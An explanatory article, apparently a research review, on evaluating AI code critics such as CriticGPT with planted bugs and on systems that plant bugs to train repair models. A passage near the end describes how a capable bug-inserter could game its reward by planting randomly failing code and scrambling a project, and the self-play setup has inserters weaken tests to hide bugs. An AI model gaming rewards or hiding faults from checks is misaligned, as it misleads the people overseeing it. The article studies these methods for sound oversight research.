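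To measure the effect of the special training, OpenAI trained critics of different sizes, the smallest with about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Even without the search procedure, CriticGPT missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT. By extending the trend for larger models, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT.

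They called this estimate naive, and there are other reasons to treat it cautiously. Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, pointed out in his 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the test bugs came from the same distribution as the training bugs, so CriticGPT was bound to do well. The contractors' filter may also have skewed the comparison. If the test bugs went through the same filter as the training bugs, many were included because ChatGPT had missed them at least once, which would favor CriticGPT. Others had got past an early CriticGPT, which would have the opposite effect, and the net effect is unknown.

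### Results on natural bugs

CriticGPT's lead over people was smaller on the bugs that earlier raters had found in ChatGPT's code. The table shows how often raters preferred the first critique in each comparison, counting a tie as half a win.

| Comparison on Human Detected Bugs | First critique preferred | 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58–67% |
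| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 57–69% |

The researchers reported 69% intervals, which are about half as wide as the usual 95% ones. The last column widens them to 95%, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. All three results are still clearly above 50%, the figure for two equally good critics.

The fall from more than 80% to 62.8% is easier to interpret on the Elo scale, which the researchers borrowed from chess. If critics A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a rater prefers A's critique is

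1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

The 80% preference rate on planted bugs corresponds to a lead of about 241 Elo points, and the 62.8% rate on natural bugs to about 91. CriticGPT's advantage over people was therefore less than half as large on natural bugs.

Part of this difference probably comes from how OpenAI chose the bugs, since a person had already caught every natural one, while contractors had made the planted ones subtle. Consistent with this, raters more often judged human-written critiques to be complete on the natural bugs. Neither set contains natural bugs that raters had missed, so the 62.8% may understate CriticGPT's advantage on those.

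The planted bugs are also simpler in that a contractor who edits a fragment of code can usually describe the bug by pointing to that fragment. The critic likewise attaches each comment to a quoted passage. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it acknowledged that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer, and that the work had focused on errors that can be pointed out in one place.

In another example from the paper, CriticGPT reviewed code with a natural bug. A user asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called `/safedir`. GPT-4 wrote code that checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that a file in a folder called `/safedir_old` would also pass this check. But it also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the user had not asked for anything else. The researchers noted that it had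 overstated the severity of its other complaints.

People who started from CriticGPT's critique could delete such complaints, and often did. They also often left comments unchanged, but rarely added new ones. Their critiques were more complete than those of people working alone and contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own. At the same level of completeness, these human-model teams raised fewer false alarms than the model alone did at any setting.

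### Errors in "flawless" answers

The researchers also looked for natural errors that people had missed. They ran CriticGPT, without the search procedure, on many ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. Most of these answers were not code, so they differed from the critic's training data. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reread the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

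The 24% covers only answers that the critic had complained about, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic had complained about a quarter of the answers, its successful complaints would amount to 6% of all the answers. Some of the difference therefore shows that the critic could pick out suspicious answers, which is useful but not the same as making reviewers four times better at finding errors.

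The critique may also have persuaded some contractors that a good answer was bad. Saunders and colleagues had guarded against this by planting a flaw and asking the person who wrote it whether readers had found it, but nobody knew in advance what was wrong with the "flawless" answers. Still, the result is encouraging, because a critic trained mainly on planted bugs in Python helped uncover hundreds of errors that people had overlooked, many outside programming.

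### Better on planted bugs, worse on natural ones

For most of the project, the researchers judged their critics by CBI on planted bugs. Near the end, they checked this measure against how often each critic wrote a complete critique of code with natural bugs, meaning one that missed no clear and severe problem. They plotted the two scores for five versions of ChatGPT and CriticGPT.

The version of CriticGPT without the search procedure did better than ChatGPT on planted bugs, but its critiques of code with natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs.

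This is what one would expect from CriticGPT's training. For instance, if contractors often plant bugs at the edges of a loop but rarely plant a misunderstanding of the user's request, the critic gets little practice at reporting misunderstandings. When it does report one, the report is more likely to be a false alarm than a match for the planted bug, so the critic may learn to stop reporting them. The paper does not list the types of bug that CriticGPT dropped, so this example is only a guess.

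CriticGPT scored higher than ChatGPT on planted bugs but covered natural errors less completely, which is a problem for anyone who wants to choose between critics by their score on planted errors. The two scores do measure different things, since one concerns a specific bug and the other concerns every severe problem in the code. The researchers thought two other causes contributed. CriticGPT's special training had made it more cautious, so it made fewer false claims but missed more, and it had received less training overall than ChatGPT.

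To separate the effect of the data from that of the amount of training, OpenAI also trained a smaller-budget version of ChatGPT on a subset of the usual ChatGPT data. All the other critics, including CriticGPT without search, beat it on both measures. Training on critiques of tampered code was therefore more useful than similar training on ordinary ChatGPT data, even for natural bugs. Adding the search procedure also improved both scores, which fits the idea that CriticGPT had become too cautious.

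The critics' ranking thus depended partly on what the researchers compared. Tests with planted bugs correctly indicated whether critique data and search helped, but gave the wrong result on whether CriticGPT without search would be more thorough than the production version of ChatGPT.

### Training a model to recognise tampering

A contractor might leave traces that give a planted bug away. If edited code had an unusual style, a critic could learn to look for the style instead of the bug, and its score would be a poor measure of how well it finds natural errors. McAleese and colleagues checked for obvious traces by training classifiers, models that read code and predict whether someone has tampered with it. They also trained the classifiers on good and bad code from many other sources to make them as strong as possible.

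Small classifiers did poorly on a test where half the code had been tampered with, and performance improved steadily with classifier size. The researchers took this as evidence that there was no trivial way to detect the planted bugs.

The result rules out crude traces, such as odd spacing, that even a small model would detect. But a large classifier could succeed by detecting either the bug itself or a contractor's habits, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which. Saunders and colleagues had raised a similar worry that a model might mark down a summary because it detects a careless writer's style, without detecting any flaw.

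The test also doesn't show that planted bugs resemble natural ones. The classifiers learned to separate tampered code from other code, and a bug that is hard to notice may still be one that ChatGPT would never produce. Testing for resemblance would require a classifier trained to tell planted bugs from natural ones.

The researchers also built the classifiers because Saunders and colleagues had found that their models were better at recognising a flawed summary than at explaining what was wrong with it. This suggested that the models had knowledge they did not put into their critiques. The gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. The result was reversed on two artificial tasks, adding numbers and answering reading-comprehension questions, so the gap depended on the task.

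McAleese and colleagues hoped that a classifier would show how many bugs a critic could detect but did not report, but it was a poor guide. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, even though the classifier had rated the code as sound. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a classifier was not enough to draw out all of the model's knowledge, and left the question for later work.

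### Competition problems

One experiment used naturally occurring bugs that no person had planted or already noticed. The researchers took difficult programming-competition problems, which come with test suites, and had a model write many solutions to each. They then paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed, using the test results as ground truth for which was correct.

Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which solution in each pair was correct, without running the code. Some of them also saw a critique of each solution. Contractors did slightly better with critiques on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, with or without critiques. Leike called the verdict on this experiment a "resounding 'maybe'" in his talk, while the paper calls the results broadly negative.

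The researchers attributed this result to an imbalance in effort. The model had made many attempts to find a plausible solution to a hard problem, but the critic wrote only one critique of each solution and could not spot the bugs. The researchers had also used an early version of CriticGPT without the search procedure, so the experiment doesn't show that the final version would have failed.

This experiment also differs from the other tests in ways unrelated to planting. Competition problems are harder than most requests to ChatGPT, and it measured whether people chose the right program instead of whether the critic named the bug. Still, it was the only test in the project that checked natural errors in code against a test suite, and it provides no support for the strong results on planted bugs.

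### What OpenAI did next

In June 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into the rating of ChatGPT's answers. By late 2025, it had moved to a different design for reviewing code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that the earlier research had shaped their methods, but that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. Trębacz had earlier devised CriticGPT's search procedure.

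The new reviewer works with Codex, OpenAI's coding system. It can read a whole software project and run code, whereas CriticGPT saw one short answer. The new reviewer's developers chose to accept lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They consider a comment worth making only if the expected benefit of catching a real bug exceeds the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm from a false alarm.

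They measured its recall on known natural errors in OpenAI's own code. An earlier reviewing model had reported these errors and people had confirmed them, so the list is biased towards errors models can find. The developers acknowledge that this test cannot check whether new findings are correct. Recall was higher on code written by people than on code written by Codex, which suggests that a score on one author's errors may not carry over to another's.

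McAleese and colleagues suggested making their tests more realistic by training models to plant bugs instead of paying people to do it, because a model's subtly wrong code would probably look more like the assistant's usual output. Leike also thought that the choice of planted errors mattered a great deal and that it was difficult to make them natural. He wanted to train models to introduce flaws that were as subtle and severe as possible, which could easily make the flaws less typical.

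## How do programs and language models plant bugs?

OpenAI's contractors planted bugs by hand, one answer at a time. Programs and language models can plant thousands of bugs in real software projects with little supervision. Researchers have built several systems that do this, mostly to train and test models that repair code. The repairing model, or solver, receives a project along with a bug report or failing test that indicates roughly what is wrong. A critic receives neither a report nor a test. A programmer who is told that `moving_average` drops its last mean can fix the function in seconds, but a critic has to notice the missing mean unaided. A bug's repair rate, the share of attempts in which a solver fixes it, is therefore weak evidence of how hard the bug is to notice.

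These systems use the usual check, keeping an edit only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. They later use the same tests to check whether a solver's repair works. *SWE-smith* (2025), a toolkit used to plant about 50,000 bugs in 128 Python projects, applies this check to bugs made by applying mechanical rules, directly instructing a language model, rewriting functions and undoing changes.

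### Mechanical edits

A rule-based inserter edits code without regard to what the code is for. It parses a function into a syntax tree, a structure that records which parts are loops, conditions and calculations. It then finds the places where its rules apply, picks one or more at random, and makes the edit. A program with one such edit is a mutant. Common rules include these:

| Rule | Before | After |
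|---|---|---|
| Change an arithmetic operator | `start + width` | `start - width` |
| Shift a constant | `+ 1` | `+ 2` |
| Swap the two sides of a calculation | `sum(window) / width` | `width / sum(window)` |
| Flip a comparison | `if age >= 18:` | `if age > 18:` |
| Negate a condition | `if paid:` | `if not paid:` |
| Exchange "and" and "or" | `paid and shipped` | `paid or shipped` |
| Delete a statement | `means.append(...)` | nothing |

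Changing `start + width` to `start - width` makes `moving_average` return 3, 5 and 0 for the list 2, 4, 6, 8 and a width of 2. The first two means are right only by luck, because Python counts a negative end position backwards from the end of the list. The inserter discards the mutant if the project's only test checks just the first mean, since that test still passes, but keeps it if a test compares the whole list and fails.

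Software engineers have used mutants to judge test suites since the 1970s, because good tests should reject most of them. They have long argued over how well mutants represent real faults. Mutants are practical for scoring critics because the program that inserts them can record the exact line and the original code, so making a reference bug takes almost no work. But each rule changes only a small piece of code, and no rule in the table would produce a function that solves the wrong problem. *SWE-smith* makes harder tasks by combining several bugs from the same file or group of files.

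### Telling a language model to plant a bug

Another method in *SWE-smith* is to show a language model a working function and ask it to add an error. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) gave this job to an agent, meaning a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. In their method, called BugInstruct, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 explored a project, decided what kind of bug to add and where, made the edit, and ran the tests to check that at least one failed. They told it not to leave comments that gave the bug away.

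The instructions also suggested kinds of bug, most of them involving data that different parts of a program share by mistake. In `moving_average`, a bug of this kind might look as follows:

```python
def moving_average(values, width, means=[]):
    """Return the mean of every run of `width` consecutive values."""
    for start in range(len(values) - width + 1):
        window = values[start:start + width]
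        means.append(sum(window) / width)
    return means
```

Python creates the default list once, when it defines the function, and every later call adds to the same list. The first call on 2, 4, 6, 8 correctly returns 3, 5, 7, but an identical second call returns 3, 5, 7, 3, 5, 7. The tests expose the bug only if they call the function more than once in the same run.

A programmer who knows this quirk of Python would spot the mistake. But Sonwane and colleagues asked for bugs that nobody could reliably find by reading the code, only by running it and inspecting its state. Such bugs make sense for training a solver that can run programs, but they would understate the ability of a critic that only reads code.

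### Keeping the mistakes in a rewrite

A model can also introduce a bug without being asked to. In the rewriting method of *SWE-smith*, the model sees only a function's first line and its specification, and writes the rest from scratch. The new version is useful as a bug only if the model has made a mistake that causes at least one test to fail.

Suppose that the model writes a faster `moving_average`, which keeps a running total instead of adding up each window afresh:

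```python
def moving_average(values, width):
    """Return the mean of every run of `width` consecutive values."""
    total = sum(values[:width])
    means = [total / width]
    for end in range(width, len(values)):
        total += values[end] - values[end - width]
        means.append(total / width)
    return means
```

The buggy version returns the right answer for [2, 4, 6, 8]. But given the list [2] and a width of 2, it returns a mean of 1, although the list contains no run of two values. The original returns an empty list, so the buggy version fails any test with a short list.

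This method is attractive because the mistake looks like one a hurried programmer would make. But the specification may leave out something the original function did, and then the model can fail a test even though its code follows the specification, as happened with many of Dong's exercises. A rewrite also replaces every line of the function, so comparing the two versions doesn't show where the error is, and someone still has to find it and write the reference bug.

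### Undoing real changes

Software projects keep a history of every change, and many of those changes fixed bugs. Suppose the author of `moving_average` really did forget the `+ 1`, and a colleague added it a month later. Undoing the colleague's change deliberately restores a natural error, and the colleague's fix serves as the reference.

The code around an old fix has usually changed since, so the old lines can't always be restored directly. *SWE-smith* collects a project's past pull requests and has a language model rewrite the current files without the changes those pull requests made. R2E-Gym, a collection that Sonwane and colleagues used for comparison, reverts selected changes that people made and keeps those that alter the test results.

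Some pull requests in a project's history add features, though, and undoing one leaves a project that works but lacks the feature. A solver with a bug report can rebuild the feature, but a critic has no reason to report it missing unless the specification calls for it. Anyone who reuses these collections to score critics should remove such cases first.

### Letting a new feature break something

Sonwane and colleagues argue that many real bugs arise when a programmer breaks existing code while adding something new. Their main method, FeatAdd, imitates this process. An agent must invent a suitable feature for a project and add it without breaking existing functions. The system then runs the project's tests, and if they all pass, the agent keeps changing the code until one fails. A language model turns the output of the failed tests into a bug report for the solver.

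For example, one agent worked on typeguard, a library that checks the types of values while a program runs. After its change, objects created near a call to the checker stayed in memory when the program had finished with them, and a test for such leaks failed. The agent had no instruction to cause a leak. Strictly speaking, then, a FeatAdd bug is a natural error by Claude Sonnet 4 that a test has caught, rather than a planted error.

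Some of the examples in the paper are hardly errors. Faker, a library that produces fake names and addresses, has a test that compares its list of modules with a fixed list. The project had added a module called "technology", so the lists no longer matched. In Pygments, which colours code for display, a test fails when the contrast of a colour style improves, to remind developers to update a stored record. The generated bug report includes the reasonable objection that improvements should be welcome. These cases are still useful for training a solver, because its task is to make the tests pass, but not for scoring a critic.

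### Intended and unintended bugs compared

Sonwane and colleagues compared BugInstruct, FeatAdd and *SWE-smith* with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks based on real bug reports. The table shows the share of bugs that three solvers repaired and the average size of the code changes.

| | *SWE-smith* | BugInstruct | FeatAdd | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired by Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% | 66.9% |
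| Repaired by GPT-5 | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% | 65.7% |
| Repaired by GPT-4o | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% | 29.3% |
| Files changed | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Net lines added | −3.2 | 12.4 | 415.9 | 5.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 did worst on FeatAdd's unintended bugs. GPT-4o, an older model, did worse on BugInstruct's intended bugs than on FeatAdd's, so the difficulty ranking depends on the solver, contrary to the paper's claim.

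The difference in size makes it hard to say why FeatAdd's bugs were harder to repair. The agent was instructed to add a complex feature with related changes in at least two files, so the solver had several hundred new lines to search. An intended bug in that much new code might have been just as hard to repair. Size also weakens the claim that FeatAdd's bugs are more realistic, because on average they involve more than three times as many files as the real tasks. Sonwane and colleagues note that about half the files were new and about half the lines were documentation, which accounts for some of the extra size.

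The size comparison is also a little unfair to FeatAdd, because it measures the whole change that introduced each FeatAdd bug but only the fix for each real bug. The FeatAdd change is mostly working code, while the fix may be one line even if the real bug arrived as part of a large change. A fairer test would compare FeatAdd's changes with the changes that introduced the real bugs.

The stronger argument for realism is the variety of the bugs. Sonwane and colleagues had a language model sort them into ten types, such as faulty conditions, mishandled inputs, broken interfaces between parts of a program, and outdated stored data. *SWE-smith*'s bugs were mostly faulty logic and conditions, as one would expect from small local edits. BugInstruct's were mostly errors in stored state or in copying shared data. FeatAdd's were spread more evenly across the types and, according to the researchers,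 resembled the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym.

But BugInstruct gave its agent a list of suggestions that all concerned shared or changing data. The agent followed them, so the narrow range of its bugs reflects that list, and a different list might well have produced a different spread. The sorting was also imperfect. For example, the paper classes the Pygments test that failed because the contrast had improved as a data-copying bug.

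The researchers also trained solvers on each kind of bug. The starting model repaired 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Extra training on FeatAdd raised the score to 51.9%, the same amount of training on BugInstruct left it unchanged, and extra training on *SWE-smith* or R2E-Gym raised it by less than one point. These differences are small, since another team estimated the typical error of a comparison on this benchmark at about two percentage points, although Sonwane and colleagues averaged three runs, which should reduce the error. The scores also measure repair, so they are weak evidence about whether a critic would learn more from FeatAdd's bugs.

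FeatAdd has two further drawbacks for scoring critics. A failed test shows that something is wrong in a change of several hundred lines, but doesn't describe the error as a reference bug must. The supply of bugs will also shrink as agents improve and break less. Sonwane and colleagues suggest using weaker models as inserters then, but a weaker model's mistakes may differ from those of the model whose work the critic has to check.

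### Training one model to plant and repair

Leike wanted OpenAI to train models to introduce flaws. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this to train a model to repair bugs. The same model either plants a bug in a project or repairs one, depending on its prompt. It earns rewards in both roles, and the researchers update it on both, so it gets better at planting and repairing bugs together.

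The inserter receives a project and the software the project needs to run, but no bug reports and no instructions for running the tests. It has to explore the project and deliver five files:

1. a script that runs a selection of the project's tests;
2. a list of the test files involved;
3. a program that reads the test output and records which tests passed;
4. the change that introduces the bug;
5. a second change that removes or weakens the tests that would expose it.

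The fifth file imitates a bug that has slipped past a project's tests. The solver starts with the buggy code and the weakened tests. Its task description consists of the missing tests, which specify the behaviour to restore more precisely than most bug reports would. The system deletes the project's version history so that the solver can't look up the original code.

Automatic checks reject faulty deliveries. The selected tests must pass on the original project, some must fail once the bug is in place, and some of those must pass again after the weakening. The bug must also change a minimum number of files. The system then restores each changed file separately. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, that file had nothing to do with the bug, and the system rejects the delivery.

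A delivery that passes goes to the solver, which usually makes eight attempts. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the inserter's reward is

- −1 if the delivery fails the checks;
- −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1;
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise.

The inserter earns 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs once in eight attempts, 0.1 for one it repairs four times, and −0.575 for one it repairs seven times. Wei and colleagues calculated that the inserter does best when the solver's true chance of repairing the bug is about 0.2 per attempt, because a harder bug too often survives all eight attempts.

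When the prompt only asked for bugs, the bug-inserting model made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Wei and colleagues tried two other prompts. One told the model to delete large pieces of code, or the contents of whole files, and then patch the rest so that the project still ran. The other told it to undo selected changes from the project's history. A random mixture of these two prompts trained the best solvers, and the deletion prompt alone did better than the plain request, though solvers improved under all three approaches.

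The inserter's reward made little difference. When the researchers ignored the solver's results and rewarded the inserter only for passing the checks, the solvers ended up almost as good. The researchers suspect that an inserter learns little about what makes a bug difficult from a single noisy number. The prompts and checks probably shaped the bugs more than the reward did.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that deleted code is not a very natural bug either, since programmers rarely publish projects with large pieces missing. To add variety, they kept some of the solver's failed repairs as new bugs and had the solver try again. Like FeatAdd's bugs, these are unintended, but the model makes them while trying to fix something.

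Their paper also describes how a very capable inserter could cheat by adding code that fails at random with exactly the ideal probability, then scrambling the whole project so that no solver could find the cause. This would earn the highest possible reward while teaching the solver nothing. The reward depends only on difficulty, so a bug can earn it without resembling any mistake a programmer would make. The researchers recommend keeping the inserter close to its original instructions and giving it a wide range of real projects.

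### An inserter with a teacher

In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that much of the effort in this kind of training is wasted. In their trial, the solver failed all four attempts on 47 of 63 planted bugs and succeeded every time on another three, so for those 50 bugs it had no mix of good and bad attempts to compare and learn from. They added a teacher model, which does not change during training, to help pick out useful bugs.

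The inserter starts from 101 real bugs that developers had already fixed. For each one, it receives the repaired project and a description of the original problem, then plants a new bug. The change must make the chosen tests fail, leave the other tests passing, and stay within limits on what the inserter may edit. These requirements rule out edits that simply break the project.

The inserter earns a reward if the bug is useful to the current solver. A bug is useful if the solver fails to repair it in all four attempts but the teacher repairs it in at least two of four, or if the solver repairs it in some attempts but less often than the teacher does. The inserter loses 1 point for a change that wrecks the project or keeps it from running, and 0.4 points for other invalid changes.

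This reward made the bugs easier. The solver repaired 8.7% of an untrained inserter's bugs in all four attempts, and 24.0% of the trained inserter's. The teacher's share rose from 39.1% to 60.0%. In React Redux, which connects web pages to a central store of data, the trained inserter deleted three lines that sent out an update if the data had changed. The solver repaired this bug in two of four attempts, and the teacher repaired it in all four. The teacher failed to repair an untrained inserter's bug in the same project in three of four attempts.

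The change in difficulty is useful for anyone training solvers, but it shows how much a planted bug's difficulty depends on the inserter's reward. If developers scored critics with bugs from a trained inserter, they would have to keep the inserter fixed, or a critic's score could change even if the critic stayed the same.

### Learning from thousands of reversed fixes

Inserters can also learn directly from real errors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, collected 13,407 real fixes from 688 projects and reversed each one, so that the fixed code became the starting point and the bug became the target. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read a correct file and write the change that breaks it. A second version describes the bug in words, and another model makes the edit. The description is phrased as ordinary editing instructions, so the editing model is not told that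 it is adding a bug.

Chen and colleagues compared these inserters with models told to edit code, rewrite it, or add a feature. Every inserter worked on the same files from SWE-bench Verified and had up to five tries at each. A bug counted only if it made a test fail and a person judged it more than a trivial change such as emptying a function. The first three inserters in the table used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

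| Source of the bugs | Repaired by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told to edit | 80% | 36% | 58% | 64% |
| Model told to rewrite | 68% | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Model told to add a feature | 59% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| Trained on reversed fixes | 48% | 32% | 42% | 44% |
| Trained on reversed fixes, with a description | 33% | 17% | 35% | 37% |
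| Real bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 92% | 70% | 94% | 97% |

Here three of the four solvers found feature bugs easier to repair than rewriting bugs, which casts some doubt on the idea that unintended side effects are especially hard to repair. The evidence on feature bugs is thin because the method seldom produced a usable one. All the percentages for feature bugs are multiples of 1/29, which suggests that they are based on a few dozen tasks at most.

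The inserters trained on reversed fixes made the hardest bugs, which Chen and colleagues present as a strength. But solvers repaired the real bugs far more often than any of the planted ones, so the trained inserters' bugs were also the least like the real bugs in repair rate. Some of that gap may exist because the real tasks are public, so solvers could have seen the fixes during training.

To judge realism, three software engineers compared each planted bug with a real one from the same code and chose the one they thought more likely to occur in practice. By majority vote, they preferred the planted bug 61.2% of the time when the inserter used a description and 55.9% when it didn't. The best result for rewriting was 51.8%, and telling a model to edit did substantially worse. Some planted bugs probably scored above 50% because the inserters produce typical-looking bugs, while real collections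 also contain odd ones.

Training on reversed fixes also reduced repetition. Chen and colleagues generated 200 changes for each of 50 files. Among the usable changes, 88% of the trained inserter's were distinct, compared with 62% for a model told to edit. The trained inserter also spread its bugs more evenly over the types, with an average per file equivalent to about four equally common types, compared with a little over two for the other model. A critic's score on a few hundred bugs is more informative if the bugs are not variations on the same few mistakes.

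The number of tokens (the short chunks of text that models process) needed per bug may decide which method people use. Telling a model to edit took 4,000 to 10,000, the trained inserter took about 17,000, rewriting took 35,000 to 63,000, and adding a feature took 2.3 million.

### Inserters built to test critics

Some researchers plant errors to test or train models that find them. Xi et al. and Song simply prompted language models to plant errors, then scored their critics on them. An earlier system, BugLab, trained one model to plant small bugs while training another to find them. Liang et al. cite SPC, a 2025 system that trains a critic of reasoning through an adversarial game. In *CyberDual* (2026), an attacking agent plants defects in real software and a reviewing agent has to catch and repair them.

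*WITNESSGYM* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the ability to prove that a reported bug is real, which critics need. Its system records which functions each test runs in six Java projects. A coding agent then plants one of ten kinds of bug in that code, such as using a value that may be missing. The system rebuilds the project and reruns the test. If the test doesn't expose the bug, the agent sees the output and tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

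The system can then rearrange the surrounding code to make the bug harder to trace. It keeps a rearrangement only if the test still exposes the bug. Building 1,300 cases this way cost about $16,500, or roughly $13 each.

The agents under test are told the kind of bug and its location, but they don't see the test that exposed it and have to write their own. The best of six combinations of agent and model succeeded in 68.9% of cases on average. Agents did worse when they had to trace longer sequences of function calls and when the system had rearranged the code more heavily.

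## How do errors planted by people differ from errors planted by models?

A programmer and a language model given the same instruction to hide a bug in a working program can plant different kinds of bug, and a critic's score would then depend on who planted it. Errors planted by people and by models may differ in the traces the edits leave, in their variety, subtlety and cost to produce, and in whether the inserter overlooks the same things as the critic. Much of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have mostly compared models' errors with natural human errors and seldom with errors that people planted.

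### Signs of editing

If planted bugs looked artificial, a critic could find them by their style. *SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether programmers can recognise bugs that came from a model. The bugs were natural errors that a model made when rewriting functions and classes in seven Python projects. Eleven people with Python experience were shown bugs from a pool of 200 real ones and 200 of the model's, and labelled them "real" or "synthetic".

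| | Labelled real | Labelled synthetic | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs | 125 | 68 | 64.77% |
| Synthetic bugs | 101 | 83 | 45.11% |
| All 377 responses | 226 | 151 | 55.17% |

Pham and colleagues concluded that the participants recognised genuine bugs reasonably well, labelling 64.77% of them correctly. But the participants also answered "real" for 55% of the synthetic bugs, and 60% of the time overall, so much of the 64.77% comes from a habit of answering "real". Their overall accuracy was 55.17%, and guessing would give about 50%. With 377 independent responses, that result would be just outside the range that chance usually produces, but these responses came from only eleven people and are not fully independent.

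The participants could barely tell the bugs apart, but that does not show that both kinds are equally hard to find. Each participant saw the faulty code, its fix, the error log and a short description by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so nobody had to search for the bug. Suppose `moving_average` is missing its `+ 1` in both a seven-line file and a forty-file project. A participant who saw only the function and its fix would label both bugs the same way, but a critic reading the whole project would have far more code to search. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' study, planted bugs that looked realistic to engineers were much harder to repair than real ones.

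A critic may also pick up traces of planting that people miss. A contractor who changes one line leaves the rest of the function in its author's style, whereas a model that rewrites the function replaces all of its code. Pham and colleagues found that some rewrites differed so much from the original code that restoring it was an unnatural way to fix the bug. A critic trained on such bugs could learn to suspect any function that doesn't match the code around it.

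### Plausible errors and faithful collections

Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, asked five models to write the wrong solutions that students might submit to 37 introductory exercises. Each program had to compile and contain exactly one non-trivial logical error. The researchers compared these with about 74,000 distinct faulty programs from a course at Virginia Tech.

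Two of the researchers then judged 401 programs without knowing their source. Students had written 205 of them and Claude Sonnet 4 the other 196, revising its drafts after automated criticism. The judges took 83.7% of the model's programs for human work. The paper concludes that the errors are indistinguishable from students' errors, but it does not report how often the judges took the students' programs for human work. If that figure was also about 84%, the judges could not tell the two apart, but if it was 99%, they had some ability to.

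The judges also rated how well each error reflected a genuine beginner's misconception, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's errors averaged 4.27 and the students' 3.78. The students' errors were genuine by definition, so a scale on which the imitations score higher cannot be measuring how closely an error resembles students' work. Keramati and colleagues explain that the scale favoured programs with a single, recognisable misconception. Students' programs often contained several slips at once or took the wrong approach altogether. The types of error differed accordingly:

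| Type of error | Students | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary, such as a missing `+ 1` | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood problem or algorithm | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Misused built-in method | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Variable used outside its scope | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistaken data type | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Endless loop | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Other, including several faults at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

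An error is plausible if somebody could have made it. A set of plausible errors can still be unfaithful if they don't occur in about the same proportions as natural ones. For example, two hundred programs that all lack the same `+ 1` would each contain a plausible error, but together they would be a very unfaithful sample of programmers' mistakes. In Keramati and colleagues' data, two randomly chosen student errors are of the same type about 19% of the time, compared with about 31% for two of the model's errors.

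A critic's score depends on fidelity as well as plausibility. Suppose a critic finds 80% of condition and boundary errors and 40% of the others. Its recall would be about 55% on the students' mixture of errors and about 68% on the model's. Researchers could correct for this by giving the rarer types more weight, but weighting can't restore a type that is missing, such as the scope errors here.

Some of the narrowness comes from the instructions. The prompt required exactly one error per program, which ruled out the students' messier attempts. A person told to add one bug to a correct program would leave them out too. BugInstruct's narrow range of bugs also reflected the suggestions in its prompt. Keramati and colleagues describe an earlier comparison with students in which GPT-4 produced an unrealistic mixture of errors until its prompt described the common ones and how often students made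 them. This remedy is useful, but someone has to count the natural errors first.

How closely generated programs resemble students' programs also depends on the model. Keramati and colleagues measured how many changes it would take to turn each generated program's syntax tree into that of the most similar student program. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 16 changes at its best, while GPT-5 never averaged below 80. Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs differed the most from one another, but they were also far from the students'. On the exercises with the most student attempts, the models' programs tended to be more varied and less like students' work. Because the measure compares whole programs, a large distance may partly reflect a different way of writing correct code.

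A collection of errors can only represent the mistakes of a particular group doing a particular kind of work. Students' mistakes are a poor guide to those of professionals, and neither group's mistakes necessarily resemble the natural errors of models. For *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024), Dou, Jia and colleagues had software engineers classify the faults in code by seven models of that period. Most were functional bugs, and syntax errors were the rarest. The researchers attribute many of the bugs to models misunderstanding what the user wanted. On difficult problems, models also chose algorithms too slow to finish in time. The mix of bugs differed between standard exercises and 140 tasks from real projects, so a model's natural errors on one kind of task may not represent its errors on another.

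### Planting model errors among human ones

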